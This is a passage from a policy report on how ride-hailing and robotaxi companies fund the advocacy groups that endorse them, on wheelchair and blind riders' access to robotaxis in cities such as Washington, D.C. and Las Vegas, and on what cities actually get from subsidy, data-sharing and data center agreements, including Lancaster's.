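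Huffman's firm earned $1.7 million from five ballot measure campaigns that year, and Proposition 22 accounted for only about 5 percent of that. In the Los Angeles Times' *California NAACP leader to step down amid conflict-of-interest criticism* (2020), Huffman denied any conflict of interest, saying that the firm worked only with campaigns the state NAACP had endorsed and that endorsements required a majority vote of the board. The payments probably amplified a position the board already held if it voted before February 2020, but they may have helped to produce that position if it voted later. Minutes of the board's votes on ballot measures would help to settle this, but Darrell Goode, a local branch president, had asked for them and couldn't get them. Huffman left the presidency in December, citing health.

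Pressure to keep quiet can also come from inside a partner organisation. The president of the San Jose branch said the state conference had reprimanded him for an article supporting another measure, Proposition 15, which Huffman's firm was being paid to oppose. He told KQED that branches understood they had to support the state organisation's positions (*California NAACP President Aids Corporate Prop Campaigns*). An officer of the Oakland branch disagreed publicly anyway.

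Proposition 22 passed with 58.6 percent of the vote. Nobody can say how much the endorsements contributed, because the companies also reached voters in many other ways. DoorDash gave restaurants "Yes on 22" takeout bags, and Uber put pop-up messages in its drivers' app (The Markup, 2020).

Before the vote, the companies were already using the same approach in other states. In October 2020 a political committee funded by Lyft sent between $2,500 and $5,000 each to 33 nonprofits and business associations in Illinois. A few months later, four of the recipients appeared as founding members of a coalition for "independent work", and two of those four were behind newspaper articles supporting it, according to The Markup's *Uber and Lyft Donated to Community Groups* (2021). The other 29 weren't among the founders the report identified, which suggests that a small donation doesn't reliably buy a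 public endorsement. A DoorDash spokesperson said it would be "very disrespectful" to suggest that any of the groups were inauthentic.

### What happened to the promises

The groups that endorsed Proposition 22 vouched for a deal in which drivers gave up employee status in exchange for new benefits. A trial court struck the measure down, an appeal court largely restored it in 2023, and the California Supreme Court upheld the first part of the deal, the drivers' contractor status, in July 2024. Justice Liu (2024), in *Castellanos v. State of California*, wrote for a unanimous court that the legislature's constitutional power over workers' compensation did not stop voters from making law on the subject. The court left open whether the measure's limits on future amendments were valid.

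The benefits were harder to enforce. After the ruling, the state agency that handles wage claims said it had no jurisdiction over people who weren't employees. The Markup's *California Companies Wrote Their Own Gig Worker Law* (2024) found that workers had filed 54 claims related to Proposition 22 and that at least 32 of them were unresolved. The attorney general's office said it could sue companies for systematic violations but did not decide individual claims. Fifty-four claims is a very small number for more than a million gig workers, which could mean that most of them got what the measure promised or that few knew where to complain.

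Some benefits reached drivers. Lyft said 85 percent of its California drivers had received at least one payment to bring their earnings up to the guaranteed minimum, and Uber said it had spent more than $1 billion on benefits. Few workers used the health subsidy. Instacart reported that 11 percent of its California workers had qualified for it and 28 percent of those had claimed it, or about 3 percent of the total. DoorDash said 80 percent of its workers already had health cover elsewhere. The companies said workers earned more than $30 an hour, while a Berkeley study put ride-hailing drivers' average at $7.12 an hour after expenses and before tips.

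In October 2025 California passed another law, Assembly Bill 1340, which gives more than 800,000 ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise and bargain over pay and conditions, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). It took effect in January 2026. Drivers remain independent contractors, but the companies must negotiate in good faith with the drivers' union (CBS News, *Newsom signs bill allowing California rideshare drivers to form union, negotiate contract*). Critics in 2020 had expected the seven-eighths rule to make such a law almost impossible to pass, but the appeal court struck out part of the measure's amendment rules in 2023. Groups that supported contractor status can now say that it didn't rule out collective bargaining, though their opponents can reply that the original measure tried to prevent it.

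### How much an endorsement is worth

Funding makes an endorsement weaker evidence of what a group's members think, and a little probability theory shows by how much. Take an invented example. A city official wants to know whether the members of a local association of older residents favour a robotaxi service, and at first considers it equally likely that they do or don't. Without company money, the association would endorse the service with probability 0.8 if its members agreed and 0.2 if they didn't. Once it endorses, the probability that its members agree is:

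(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80

Now suppose that the company funds the association, and that the money raises the chance of an endorsement from unwilling members' leaders from 0.2 to 0.5. The same endorsement now gives:

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62

The official still learns something from the letter, since 0.62 is more than 0.5. The letter would be worthless only if the association were just as likely to endorse when its members disagreed. An official who doesn't know about the grant will put the probability at 0.80 when the evidence supports only 0.62.

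Suppose instead that the money only amplifies sincere views. It leaves the 0.2 unchanged but raises the 0.8 to 0.95, because an association that agrees can now afford to write. The probability after an endorsement is then about 0.83, slightly higher than without funding. The letter is good evidence about that association's members, but it may be poor evidence about the city's older residents in general, because the company could have looked through 20 associations and funded the one that liked its plans.

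Officials often hear from several groups at once. Suppose that five such associations draw on the same population, so that either all five memberships favour the service or none does. Each unfunded endorsement multiplies the odds that they favour it by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Five independent ones multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the probability from 0.5 to more than 0.99. With funding, each endorsement multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so five independent ones multiply them by about 10.5 and raise the probability to 0.91. But if one funder's consultant drafts a letter that all five sign whenever any of them does, the other four signatures add no information, and the probability is 0.62, the same as after a single funded endorsement.

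When five groups in a coalition take the same position, they have usually made more than one independent decision but fewer than five. Identical wording suggests a shared author, as when the same article in favour of independent work ran in two Chicago newspapers a week apart. If NAACP branches have to follow the state conference, ten branch endorsements of Proposition 22 count for much less than ten separate judgments. Similarly, if five community groups that oppose a company depend on one union for money, their objections are not fully independent.

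A company has good reason to want a long and varied list of supporters. The political scientist Geoff Lorenz studied 13,000 organisations' positions on 4,700 bills in Congress, Chicago Booth Review reports. The variety of a bill's supporters, relative to that of its opponents, was a better predictor of whether a committee would consider the bill than the number of groups or the amount they spent on lobbying. Going from below-average to above-average variety raised the chance of consideration by 9 percentage points. Lorenz thinks committees sensibly treat variety as a sign of broad support. Companies therefore have a reason to manufacture variety, and committees can be misled when the varied groups share a funder.

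### How to find the money

A researcher can start with the tax returns of a company's foundation. The foundation's name may not resemble the company's, and the returns list recipients by name and place but not tax number, so the researcher has to match them by hand. The data in *Hall of Mirrors* include only grants of more than $5,000, so the Illinois cheques would have been too small to include even if a foundation had written them. The recipient's own filings may also be missing. In 2020, the state NAACP had not filed a California tax return since 2015.

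Reporters used campaign finance records, which give dates and amounts, to find the payments to AC Public Affairs. A search for "NAACP" would have missed those payments, so it helps to search for the names of a group's leaders and any businesses they own. The records cover spending by political committees, but they become hard to follow when one committee gives to another. A coalition that isn't registered as a committee may not have to disclose anything.

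Many nonprofits name their sponsors on their websites or in annual dinner programmes. The website of Arc of Justice, a New York group whose leader wrote in favour of independent work, listed Uber and a public relations firm as "benefactors". Sponsor pages often leave out amounts and dates. Groups can also edit these pages, so reporters should save copies. They should also check membership lists with the members. Four Buffalo groups appeared on the website of New York's coalition for independent work although they had not agreed to join. The coalition removed them after an exchange of emails and blamed an outside consultant for the error.

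A document's metadata can also show who created it. When a watchdog group examined letters from nonprofits supporting a bailout of an Ohio power company, it found that a lobbyist for the company had created all of the files.

Opponents may have funders too, as with Uber-supported opposition to Waymo, and California now publishes a sheet that makes some of these links easier to check. The California Secretary of State's *Official Top Funders* (2026) covers a proposed ballot measure that would make ride-hailing companies liable for more cases of sexual misconduct. It lists an association of trial lawyers, who could gain from wider liability, as a major funder and the group Consumer Watchdog as an endorser. The sheet doesn't show whether the funders also give money to Consumer Watchdog, so a reporter would still have to ask.

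None of these sources reliably shows direct gifts from a company, personal gifts from its executives, free services or a promise of future support. A board member or official can ask the group how much it has received from the company, what share of its budget that is, who drafted the letter and when the board voted. The search should also continue past the date of the endorsement. In March 2021 the head of the Urban League of Essex County, New Jersey, published an article in favour of app-based work, and a month later DoorDash sponsored the group's gala for $5,000. DoorDash said the sponsorship was part of a long-term partnership with the National Urban League, and a reporter could check this by looking for earlier gifts.

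## Who benefits from accessibility programmes?

Ride-hailing and robotaxi companies often tell officials that their services help disabled people. To check the claim, an official needs to know which disabled people gain, how much, when, and whether the law already required the benefit. The answers vary because disabled people need different things from a car. A blind passenger with a guide dog can ride in an ordinary sedan if the driver accepts the dog. A wheelchair user who can move to a car seat can also ride in a sedan, with a folding chair in the trunk. Someone who can't leave a heavy power wheelchair needs a vehicle with a ramp, more headroom and a way to fasten the chair to the floor.

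The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects guide dog users much better than people in power wheelchairs. It forbids transport companies to discriminate, so a driver may not turn away a guide dog, but it doesn't make taxi companies buy accessible cars. *NCD letter to DOT OCR on WAV ground transportation* (2026), from the National Council on Disability, an independent federal advisory agency, quotes an official explanation that a taxi company with only ordinary cars "need never obtain an accessible vehicle". A company that buys vans must make them accessible or show that it gives wheelchair users an equivalent service. A company that promises to carry guide dogs is therefore only promising to obey the law, but it adds something if it provides wheelchair vans in a city that doesn't require them.

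### Ride-hailing's record

Uber and Lyft at first made travel easier for many blind people because subsidies kept fares low. But Black and Zivarts, in *Robotaxis Won't Get Us There* (2023), report that Uber's average US fare rose 83 percent between the third quarter of 2019 and the third quarter of 2022, which made ride-hailing a rare luxury for most disabled people. Black uses a wheelchair, Zivarts has low vision, and both worked for the advocacy group Disability Rights Washington. When a robotaxi company promises similar benefits, officials should ask what rides will cost once the company needs to make a profit.

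Guide dog users also found that drivers often broke the law. *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) cites an online survey from 2023 and 2024 in which 73 percent of guide dog users who took ride-hailing reported cancelled trips. Almost half of passengers who used a cane or a sighted guide did too, so dogs explain only part of the problem. These are shares of passengers rather than trips, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Olivia Norman, a guide dog user, told a District of Columbia hearing in July 2026 that Uber and Lyft drivers refuse about half the time.

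The Justice Department has sued Uber twice under the ADA. In 2021 it sued over waiting fees charged to passengers who needed extra time to get into the car, and Uber settled the next year. In September 2025 the department sued again, alleging that drivers routinely refused people with service animals or folding wheelchairs. Uber disputed the allegations. Lawsuits like these can take years, so they offer little immediate help to passengers who are refused a ride.

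Passengers who have to stay in their wheelchairs have gained much less from ride-hailing. According to the National Council on Disability, ride-hailing companies provide wheelchair-accessible vehicles in only about ten American cities. Some accessible services also stop for the night. *Wheelchair Accessible Rideshare* (Che, 2026) describes an evening cutoff that strands riders. State law explains some of the gaps. John Morris, who runs the Wheelchair Travel site, told the council in 2025 that Uber and Lyft operated no wheelchair-accessible vehicles in Florida, where the state has stopped cities from requiring them. In Boston, he could get one from either company.

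Washington, D.C., requires taxi companies to make 20 percent of their fleets wheelchair accessible, but it did not require this of Uber and Lyft when it allowed them to operate. In 2025 the city's taxis completed more than 166,000 wheelchair-accessible rides. Taxis provide about 96 percent of such rides in the city, according to NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* That leaves about 7,000 a year, or 19 a day, for Uber, Lyft and all other providers. Uber's contribution isn't purely voluntary, because a 2024 settlement in a discrimination lawsuit requires it to give drivers incentives to provide accessible rides.

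Advocates in the city also blame ride-hailing for damaging the taxi service they depend on. Two of them, Kelly Mack and Heidi Case, told Kagan-Kans that getting around had been improving until about ten years ago and has become harder since. Ride-hailing could well have had this effect, because a 20 percent rule produces fewer accessible taxis as the fleet shrinks, and the fleet shrinks when passengers move to companies the rule doesn't cover. But the pandemic also drove taxis off the road, and Morris dates the loss of Atlanta's last few wheelchair taxis to that period. Yearly counts of accessible taxi rides would help separate the two causes, since a decline that began soon after Uber arrived would point to ride-hailing and a sudden drop in 2020 to the pandemic.

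A 2018 California law, Senate Bill 1376, created a public fund for accessible service, which ride-hailing companies finance with a fee of ten cents a trip. A company can subtract what it spends on its own wheelchair service if it meets the state's standards, which include response times. This spending can therefore look voluntary when it only replaces fees the company already owed. Suppose a company provides 100 million trips in a year and so owes $10 million. If it spends $8 million on wheelchair vans, it pays the other $2 million into the fund, and its total bill is the same as if it had bought no vans. Passengers benefit from the vans either way, but the legislature deserves the credit for the first $10 million, and at most the spending above that is voluntary.

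### The blind riders' case for robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver who could refuse a guide dog, as human drivers have often done even though the law has long prohibited it. Stanley (2025), in *I am blind. Self-driving cars like Waymo give people like me independence*, calls refusals "a weekly, if not daily, indignity". Stanley, who works on advocacy for the American Council of the Blind, told the July hearing about a first robotaxi ride in Phoenix: "I was in a vehicle all by myself. I had autonomy." Very few legally blind people can be alone in a car whenever they like, as most sighted adults can.

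*Navigating Toward AI* (Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman, 2026) measures how widely blind people share this enthusiasm. Their employer, the American Foundation for the Blind, surveyed 1,735 American adults between July and October 2025. Among blind and low-vision respondents, 47 percent thought it "extremely important" for companies to develop autonomous vehicles, against 12 percent of sighted respondents. The obvious explanation is that 83 percent of the blind and low-vision group didn't drive, compared with 9 percent of people without disabilities. No other disability group's opinion differed markedly from that of nondisabled people. Companies that cite surveys like this to show that "disabled people" want robotaxis are therefore mostly describing the views of blind people.

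Blind people who had tried an autonomous vehicle were less satisfied than other riders. Only 49 percent called the experience fully accessible, compared with 75 percent of sighted riders and 75 percent of nondisabled riders (Kagan-Kans cites the latter group). The comparison is rough because only 35 blind or low-vision riders answered, which gives the 49 percent figure a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. The figures also don't measure satisfaction with Waymo specifically, because 41 percent of riders across the whole survey had been in a self-driving Tesla, which in 2025 usually had a person in the driver's seat.

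The blind riders complained that they had trouble finding the car, lacked sounds to guide them to it, and sometimes got out far from where they wanted to be. Companies can fix much of this with software and better customer service, but it's harder to replace a driver who walks a passenger to the door. The San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board (2026) warned its city about people who rely on human help to complete a trip safely and who lose that help when the car has no driver.

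Cost also limits the benefit. Only 36 percent of the disabled riders in the foundation's survey said they could afford an autonomous ride whenever they wanted one, and 22 percent said they couldn't afford another at all. The respondents were better educated and more often employed than disabled people in general, so these figures probably overstate how affordable the rides are. In the same survey, 98 percent thought good public transport was at least somewhat important, while 47 percent thought the same of developing autonomous vehicles, so the results don't support cutting bus routes because robotaxis have arrived.

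Robotaxis also affect disabled pedestrians, even those who never book a ride. Black and Zivarts recount testimony to Congress about a researcher who tested a driving model with images of a woman pushing herself backwards in a wheelchair. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should go ahead. The test covered one model, in 2023 or earlier, and doesn't show how today's robotaxis behave. Officials can ask companies for their recent test results with wheelchair users, cane users and others who move in unusual ways.

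### Using disabled people's stories

Blind passengers have appeared in the industry's publicity almost from the start. In 2012, Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, gave its first ride to an outsider, Steve Mahan, a blind man who had run the Santa Clara Valley Blind Center. In 2015 he became the first person to ride in one of its cars on public roads without a safety driver. More recently, Waymo published an article about two blind leaders of the National Federation of the Blind crossing San Francisco in its car, with "game changer" in the headline. The federation gave its own account in *From the Backseat to the Driver's Seat*.

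Black and Zivarts object to this use of disabled people. They write that companies promise a more inclusive future "in exchange for our stories and our support", but answer to investors and can drop disabled people's needs when they become expensive. Kagan-Kans recounts that Zivarts took a Waymo ride in 2024 expecting to hate it, but described "an unexpected sense of freedom" and for once did not have to explain the trip to another person.

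One low-vision passenger's pleasant trip doesn't answer the objections Black and Zivarts had raised in the earlier article, that wheelchair users couldn't board, that fares might be too high and that poor and rural areas might get no service. It is evidence against the suspicion that companies have manufactured blind people's enthusiasm, because Zivarts was a published critic with no reason to flatter Waymo. The stories are true of the people who tell them, but they become misleading when a company uses them to answer a question about wheelchairs.

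### Waymo's network and the "We Will Ride" scorecard

Waymo lists 20 organisations in its Accessibility Network, six of which serve blind people. The others include the National Association of the Deaf, the United Spinal Association and several groups for older people. Waymo describes the arrangement as a direct partnership and doesn't list any payments.

One member, the American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD), runs a project that grades the industry that funds it. AAPD's *We Will Ride* lists the sponsors as Uber, Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The project's name comes from a rallying cry of disabled protesters who demanded accessible buses in Colorado in 1978. The project brings together ten national disability organisations, five of which also belong to Waymo's network.

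AAPD launched its scorecard in 2019 to track carmakers' progress towards a vehicle that people with many kinds of disability can use, including those in power wheelchairs. The grades come from a survey of the companies. By 2022 the scorecard had 31 criteria, and AAPD (2022) announced "significant internal accessibility progress" while noting that no manufacturer sold a fully accessible vehicle that wheelchair users could use without expensive modifications. A company can make internal progress by consulting disability groups and setting up a committee, without building a ramp. Waymo described this kind of progress when it publicised the 2020 edition. Readers can learn more from a scorecard like this by separating the points for consultation from the points for vehicles that people can board.

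AAPD's conflict of interest grew when it extended the scorecard for 2025 and 2026 from carmakers to robotaxi operators and ride-hailing companies, a group that includes all three of its sponsors. AAPD argues that only close work with the companies will produce an accessible vehicle, and engineers do need advice from wheelchair users before they finish a design. But a high score for a sponsor would persuade few outsiders on its own. AAPD could have someone with no ties to the industry grade the same survey answers, or publish the answers so that anyone could grade them.

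AAPD has kept some independence from its sponsors. On 4 December 2026, AAPD (2026) and another advocacy group, the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, welcomed the D.C. Council's first vote on new rules for taxis and ride-hailing. Companies could face fines for long delays to wheelchair rides and for each accessible trip they fail to complete. A 25-cent surcharge on trips in inaccessible vehicles would help pay for accessible ones. The rules would apply to Uber. AAPD's support would be stronger evidence of its independence if Uber had fought the accessibility provisions.

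Other partners have also kept their own priorities. The American Foundation for the Blind (2026), a member of Waymo's network, published the unflattering figures on blind riders' experiences, and in July it urged the D.C. Council to add accessibility requirements to a bill that would allow robotaxis. In February the American Council of the Blind (2026), also a member, asked the Senate for a national framework for autonomous vehicles. Companies want one too, but blind people have their own reasons to want the cars available nationwide. Also in February, the CCD Transportation Task Force (2026), a coalition covering many disabilities, asked Congress for vehicles with ramps and automatic wheelchair securement. Blind riders could do without either feature, so a legislator who hears only from blind people's organisations may not learn how much these features matter to wheelchair users.

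### Cruise's accessible Origin

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, came closer than Waymo to a driverless vehicle that wheelchair users could board. It launched its accessible vehicle programme at an event in September 2023, where Black heard executives and disabled leaders talk about partnership and toured a prototype of a wheelchair-accessible version of the Origin, a purpose-built robotaxi. Cruise still had no answer to basic questions such as how to secure a wheelchair, although its ordinary cars were already driving around San Francisco.

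Within months, Cruise suspended its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. It also halted production of the Origin. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and wheelchair users never got a regular service.

Cruise's accessible Origin probably wasn't a publicity stunt, since the company had built a prototype and the crisis that ended the work was unrelated to wheelchair access. But Cruise had put its inaccessible cars on the road first, so any setback was bound to hurt wheelchair users the most. An official who had counted the Origin as a benefit in September 2023 would have had to remove it before the end of the year. Officials should treat a prototype as a forecast and ask what the company will provide if the vehicle never arrives.

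### What wheelchair users could ride in late 2026

By December 2026 no company offered a robotaxi that passengers could ride in while seated in their wheelchairs. In some of the 11 cities where it operated in July, Waymo works with local organisations that provide accessible vans with human drivers. Morris has used the service in San Francisco and called it "relatively equivalent" to what other passengers get. In Atlanta in August 2025, Morris watched three or four Waymos pass a hotel but had to take public transport, because Waymo offered no van there and the city had no wheelchair taxis. One traveller's experience can't show how the van service compares on average, so a city would need the waiting times and the share of requests completed for both vans and robotaxis.

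Waymo explains that it makes technology rather than cars. Its spokesperson told the D.C. hearing that it hadn't found an electric vehicle that was both fully wheelchair accessible and suitable for its equipment. *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (Fitzgerald, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the bulky batteries in the floors of electric cars, which get in the way of a ramp. Tesla says it is developing an accessible autonomous vehicle but has given no date. Zoox designed its own vehicle, but wheelchairs don't fit in it, so a company that controls the design won't necessarily make it accessible.

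### The Nevada complaint

On 20 August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority approved applications from Waymo, Tesla and Aviari, a subsidiary of Uber, to carry paying passengers in the county that includes Las Vegas. According to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026), Tesla may run up to 5,000 vehicles in its first year, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each. The companies had to meet several requirements before starting service, including any accessibility requirements that applied.

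Six days later Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate from New York, petitioned the authority to halt Waymo's launch. Brickl uses a power wheelchair that weighs 388 pounds and can't ride in an ordinary car. Corbin Girnus (2026) reports in *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb* that she was planning a trip to Las Vegas and that one transport company had quoted her hotel $373 each way for the airport ride. Brickl argued that Waymo hadn't shown how it would serve people like her, and that robotaxis could take business from the few accessible services that remain.

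Under Nevada law (*NRS 706B.180*), a driverless car company must let passengers indicate that they need a wheelchair-accessible autonomous vehicle. If it can't supply one, it must direct them to another accessible provider or means of transport, "if available". As written, a company could comply by giving the passenger a phone number, and might not have to do even that in a city with no accessible provider. Fitzgerald overstated the law when the dispute reached the national press in September, writing that it requires companies to provide wheelchair-accessible vehicles on request.

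The authority told reporters that someone who wasn't a party to the case could challenge its decision only in court. Brickl and Fitzgerald both dispute this, and Fitzgerald points to a 15-day window for petitions in state law. The authority also said it makes companies deal with accessibility before it issues the final permit, but didn't explain what they must do to satisfy it. Waymo said it would comply with Nevada's requirements and was looking at ways to go beyond them. Waymo opened in Las Vegas on 14 September (Zoltek, 2026, *Waymo launches driverless taxi service in Las Vegas*), so the petition didn't stop the launch.

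Brickl has campaigned against Waymo in other states, but she owns stock in its parent company, so she has no obvious financial reason to want it to fail. Her legal argument looks weak if the referral rule is all that Nevada requires. Her practical question is a good one, and Waymo could answer it by publishing the name, prices, hours and weight limit of the provider it sends wheelchair users to.

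### Launching before accessible vehicles exist

Some wheelchair users in D.C. want the city to keep robotaxis out until the companies have accessible vehicles ready. They point mainly to Uber and Lyft, which entered the city without a wheelchair requirement and still provide very few accessible rides. A city has the most bargaining power before it grants permission. Once a company is carrying everyone else, it may see little reason to hurry to add an expensive vehicle for a small group of passengers.

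Blind people would bear much of the harm from a delay. They could use the existing cars now, while an accessible robotaxi would take a few years to design and build even if companies started today, according to Kagan-Kans. A ban in one city might not make that vehicle arrive any sooner. The D.C. bill would let each company run up to 200 robotaxis, whereas Nevada has approved up to 7,000 for the Las Vegas area alone. Companies are unlikely to redesign their vehicles for the smaller market, though a federal rule or several large states acting together might persuade them to.

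Cities can make wheelchair-accessible service a condition of launch, because a company can hire accessible vans with human drivers from the first day. The National Council on Disability wants federal rules requiring taxi, ride-hailing and robotaxi companies to keep a percentage of wheelchair-accessible vehicles in service everywhere they operate. It also wants a share of each robotaxi fleet to be both autonomous and accessible, whether the company builds those vehicles, leases them or contracts with another firm. Waymo says it doesn't make cars, which is a fair objection to an immediate deadline for accessible robotaxis, but it can still provide vans, as it already does in some cities. Jonathan Rogers, who runs D.C.'s Department of For-Hire Vehicles, told NOTUS that taxi companies are in "the exact same position". They don't own most of their fleets, but the city still requires 20 percent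 of the vehicles to be accessible.

Officials also need to count the accessible rides that existing services lose. Suppose robotaxis took enough business from D.C.'s taxis to cut their accessible rides by a tenth. Wheelchair users would lose about 16,600 rides a year, or 45 a day. If an accessible van completes nine trips a day, the robotaxi companies would have to keep five vans running all year to replace those rides. A company that ran three vans could truthfully advertise thousands of accessible rides while the city's total fell. The actual drop in taxi rides could be much smaller or larger, so a city should start recording accessible taxi rides, waiting times and refusals before the first robotaxi arrives.

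Allowing a company to launch robotaxis if it also provides human-driven vans for wheelchair users, at the same fare and with similar waiting times, therefore seems fairer than banning the launch or allowing it unconditionally. Blind passengers would get their rides now, and wheelchair users would have a service they can use while the design work continues. However, the vans could become permanent, because a company that meets its duty with them has less reason to develop an accessible robotaxi. A city can reduce that risk by approving a small fleet first and letting it grow only if the company meets targets for wheelchair service and for progress on the accessible robotaxi.

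## What do cities receive and give up in partnership agreements?

A city that lets robotaxis launch only if the company also serves wheelchair users has to put that condition in a permit or a contract, and the wording determines how much protection it gives. The same is true when a city subsidises rides or lets a developer build a data center. News reports usually give a headline figure, such as a sum of money or a number of jobs. To find out what the city really gets, a reader can check eight things in the text:

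1. Who signs? If only a subsidiary with no assets signs, the city may have nobody to collect from.
2. What does the city give? It may grant tax relief, a subsidy or an exemption from future rules.
3. Can an outsider measure each promise? "20,000 gallons a day" is measurable and "good faith efforts" is not.
4. When does each promise start, and how long does it last?
5. Who monitors the company, and do they have to publish what they find?
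6. What happens if the company breaks a promise, and who can take it to court?
7. Does the agreement bind a later owner?
8. What stays secret?

### Subsidised rides and shared data

In March 2016 Altamonte Springs, a suburb of Orlando, Florida, began paying part of the fare for Uber trips within the city, after a plan for on-demand minibuses fell through. It paid 20 percent, or 25 percent if the trip began or ended at the commuter rail station, and set aside $500,000 for the first year. At the 20 percent rate, a resident paid $8 for a $10 ride, and the budget would have covered 250,000 such rides. The city ran little risk of overspending, but at $8 a ride Uber was no substitute for a bus. Uber treated its trip records as confidential, which limited what residents could learn about who used the subsidy.

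Innisfil, an Ontario town of about 36,000 people, chose Uber instead of starting a bus service. From May 2017, passengers paid C$3 to C$5 for trips to a few main destinations, and the town paid the rest. They got C$5 off other local trips. Officials had estimated that one bus would cost C$270,000 a year and two C$610,000. By the end of 2017, the town had paid about C$150,000 for 26,700 trips, or C$5.62 each. In 2018 it paid about C$640,000 for 86,000 trips, or C$7.44 each.

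By its second year, the service cost more than two buses would have, although two buses couldn't have collected people from their doors across a large and mostly rural town. A half-empty bus can take another passenger for almost nothing, whereas Innisfil owed a new subsidy for every Uber trip, so its bill grew with ridership. In April 2019 the town raised the flat fares by C$1, cut the discount on other trips to C$4 and limited each resident to 30 subsidised trips a month. Someone who commutes five days a week makes about 43 trips a month, so the cap restricted the people who used the service most like public transport. A town signing such a deal should settle in advance who pays if ridership triples.

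Boston asked Uber for information instead, and in January 2015 Uber agreed to send the city quarterly records of each trip's time, distance, duration, and starting and ending ZIP codes. The deal required little of Uber and made it look cooperative just after New York's taxi regulator had suspended five of its six bases for withholding trip records. Using ZIP codes protected passengers' privacy, but a ZIP code covers so many streets that planners couldn't tell which junctions Uber's cars were clogging. The city also had to keep the records largely to itself, and by 2016 officials said they had got little use from them.

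Massachusetts passed a law that year requiring every ride-hailing company to report its trips, and the state then published totals for each town. Nearly 35 million rides began in Boston in 2017. The totals are less detailed than the records Uber sent to Boston, but they cover every company and are public.

In July 2018, Waymo announced a small trial with Valley Metro, the Phoenix area's transit agency. It first carried some of the agency's employees. In 2019 it began carrying a small group of customers of RideChoice, a subsidised service for older and disabled people, with a trained operator in the car. The pandemic interrupted the trial in March 2020. An agency can learn from a trial like this how its customers like the cars, but the trial doesn't guarantee those customers any future service or fare. An agency that introduces a company to its disabled customers could ask for guarantees of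 both in return.

### Ten data center agreements

Data center contracts involve much larger sums, and until 2026 hardly anyone had compared them. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, spent the summer collecting them from news reports and through public records requests. Its August post, *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, counts Lancaster's agreement and seven others. Its later report, *Before Breaking Ground*, compares ten, although a sentence near the end still refers to eight.

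The report describes all ten agreements as executed, but St. Louis was still preparing its final text, and Frederick County, Maryland, had put its agreement out for public comment. For Warrenton, Missouri, the Federation lists a cost-benefit analysis of the agreement. Only Lancaster calls its contract a community benefits agreement. The others have names such as "development agreement" or "memorandum of agreement", so a reporter who searches for the usual term will miss most of them.

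Nine of the ten agreements deal with taxes and eight with payments to the community, but only six cover water and five cover noise. Two set a noise limit in decibels. Festus, Missouri, allows 60 decibels at the nearest homes' property line. Frederick County allows 55 at the edge of the site, where its zoning would have permitted 70, which sounds roughly three times as loud.

Many of the other promises are hard to enforce. In Marysville, Ohio, the developer will cooperate on road and traffic problems in a "commercially reasonable manner". In DeKalb, Illinois, clean energy is optional. Pima County, Arizona, can't get a court to order the developer to keep its promises, and must take disputes over renewable energy to nonbinding mediation.

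The Federation's own summaries show that at least two of the agreements have binding terms on employment, although the Federation concludes that none do. El Paso, Texas, can reduce the developer's tax rebate if the developer employs fewer than 50 people. In Warrenton, the developer must create 70 jobs that pay an average of at least $100,000, or make extra payments. But 70 jobs is a small number for a project that will lead the city to issue $85 billion in bonds.

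### The Lancaster agreement, clause by clause

Lancaster's contract is a good example to study because its full text is public. The version prepared for the council's vote, City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), is between the city and three Delaware companies that own the building sites. The developer behind those companies is Chirisa Technology Parks, according to WHP 580's *Lancaster Council Votes on Data Center Agreement* (2025). Neither Chirisa nor CoreWeave, the cloud company that will rent the first building, is a party to the agreement.

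The city had less to bargain with than the result suggests. In February 2025 its zoning officer had advised that data centers were already permitted on both campuses, and the developers had bought the land and begun demolition. The city could offer them certainty, by agreeing that the stricter zoning rules it was drafting for data centers would not apply to this project. The western campus keeps its exemption only if the developers submit plans within two years. Nobody has published an estimate of what the new rules would have cost them. Lancaster gave no tax breaks, according to the city's own summary, *About the Community Benefits Agreement*.

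The $20 million depends entirely on the two buildings planned for the eastern campus. For each building, $5 million is due around the time construction starts and another $5 million within 30 days of opening. Half of the money goes to an economic development fund and half to the city's sustainability fund. Nothing is due to either fund for the western building, which will be about as large as the other two combined. If the second eastern building never goes ahead, the city will get $10 million.

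The payments that do fall due are well secured. The developers must provide a bank's letter of credit for the full $20 million or, if the city agrees, a guarantee from a large company, so the city can collect even if the Delaware companies have no cash. A six-member committee, including two representatives of the developers, will decide how to spend the economic development money. The mayor appoints one member with the council's consent, but no seat is reserved for people who live near the sites.

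The promise of 100 percent clean energy is weaker than it sounds. A developer can keep it by buying renewable energy certificates, which are tradable credits for clean power, from anywhere in the United States, so the electricity that reaches Lancaster could still come from a gas plant. The city must treat the clause as satisfied for the agreement's full 20 years if the developer shows, before a building opens, that the building has a ten-year contract for clean power or certificates. A building can also open with only 80 or 60 percent clean energy if its owner makes a one-off payment of $2.5 million to $10 million. A separate $10 million letter of credit secures these payments.

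The water clause is much stronger. It caps each campus at 20,000 gallons a day, far below the previous user's average of 100,000 to 125,000, according to the city. But the annual report the developers must present to the council covers only energy. The city can presumably read the water meters, but residents have no guarantee of seeing the figures.

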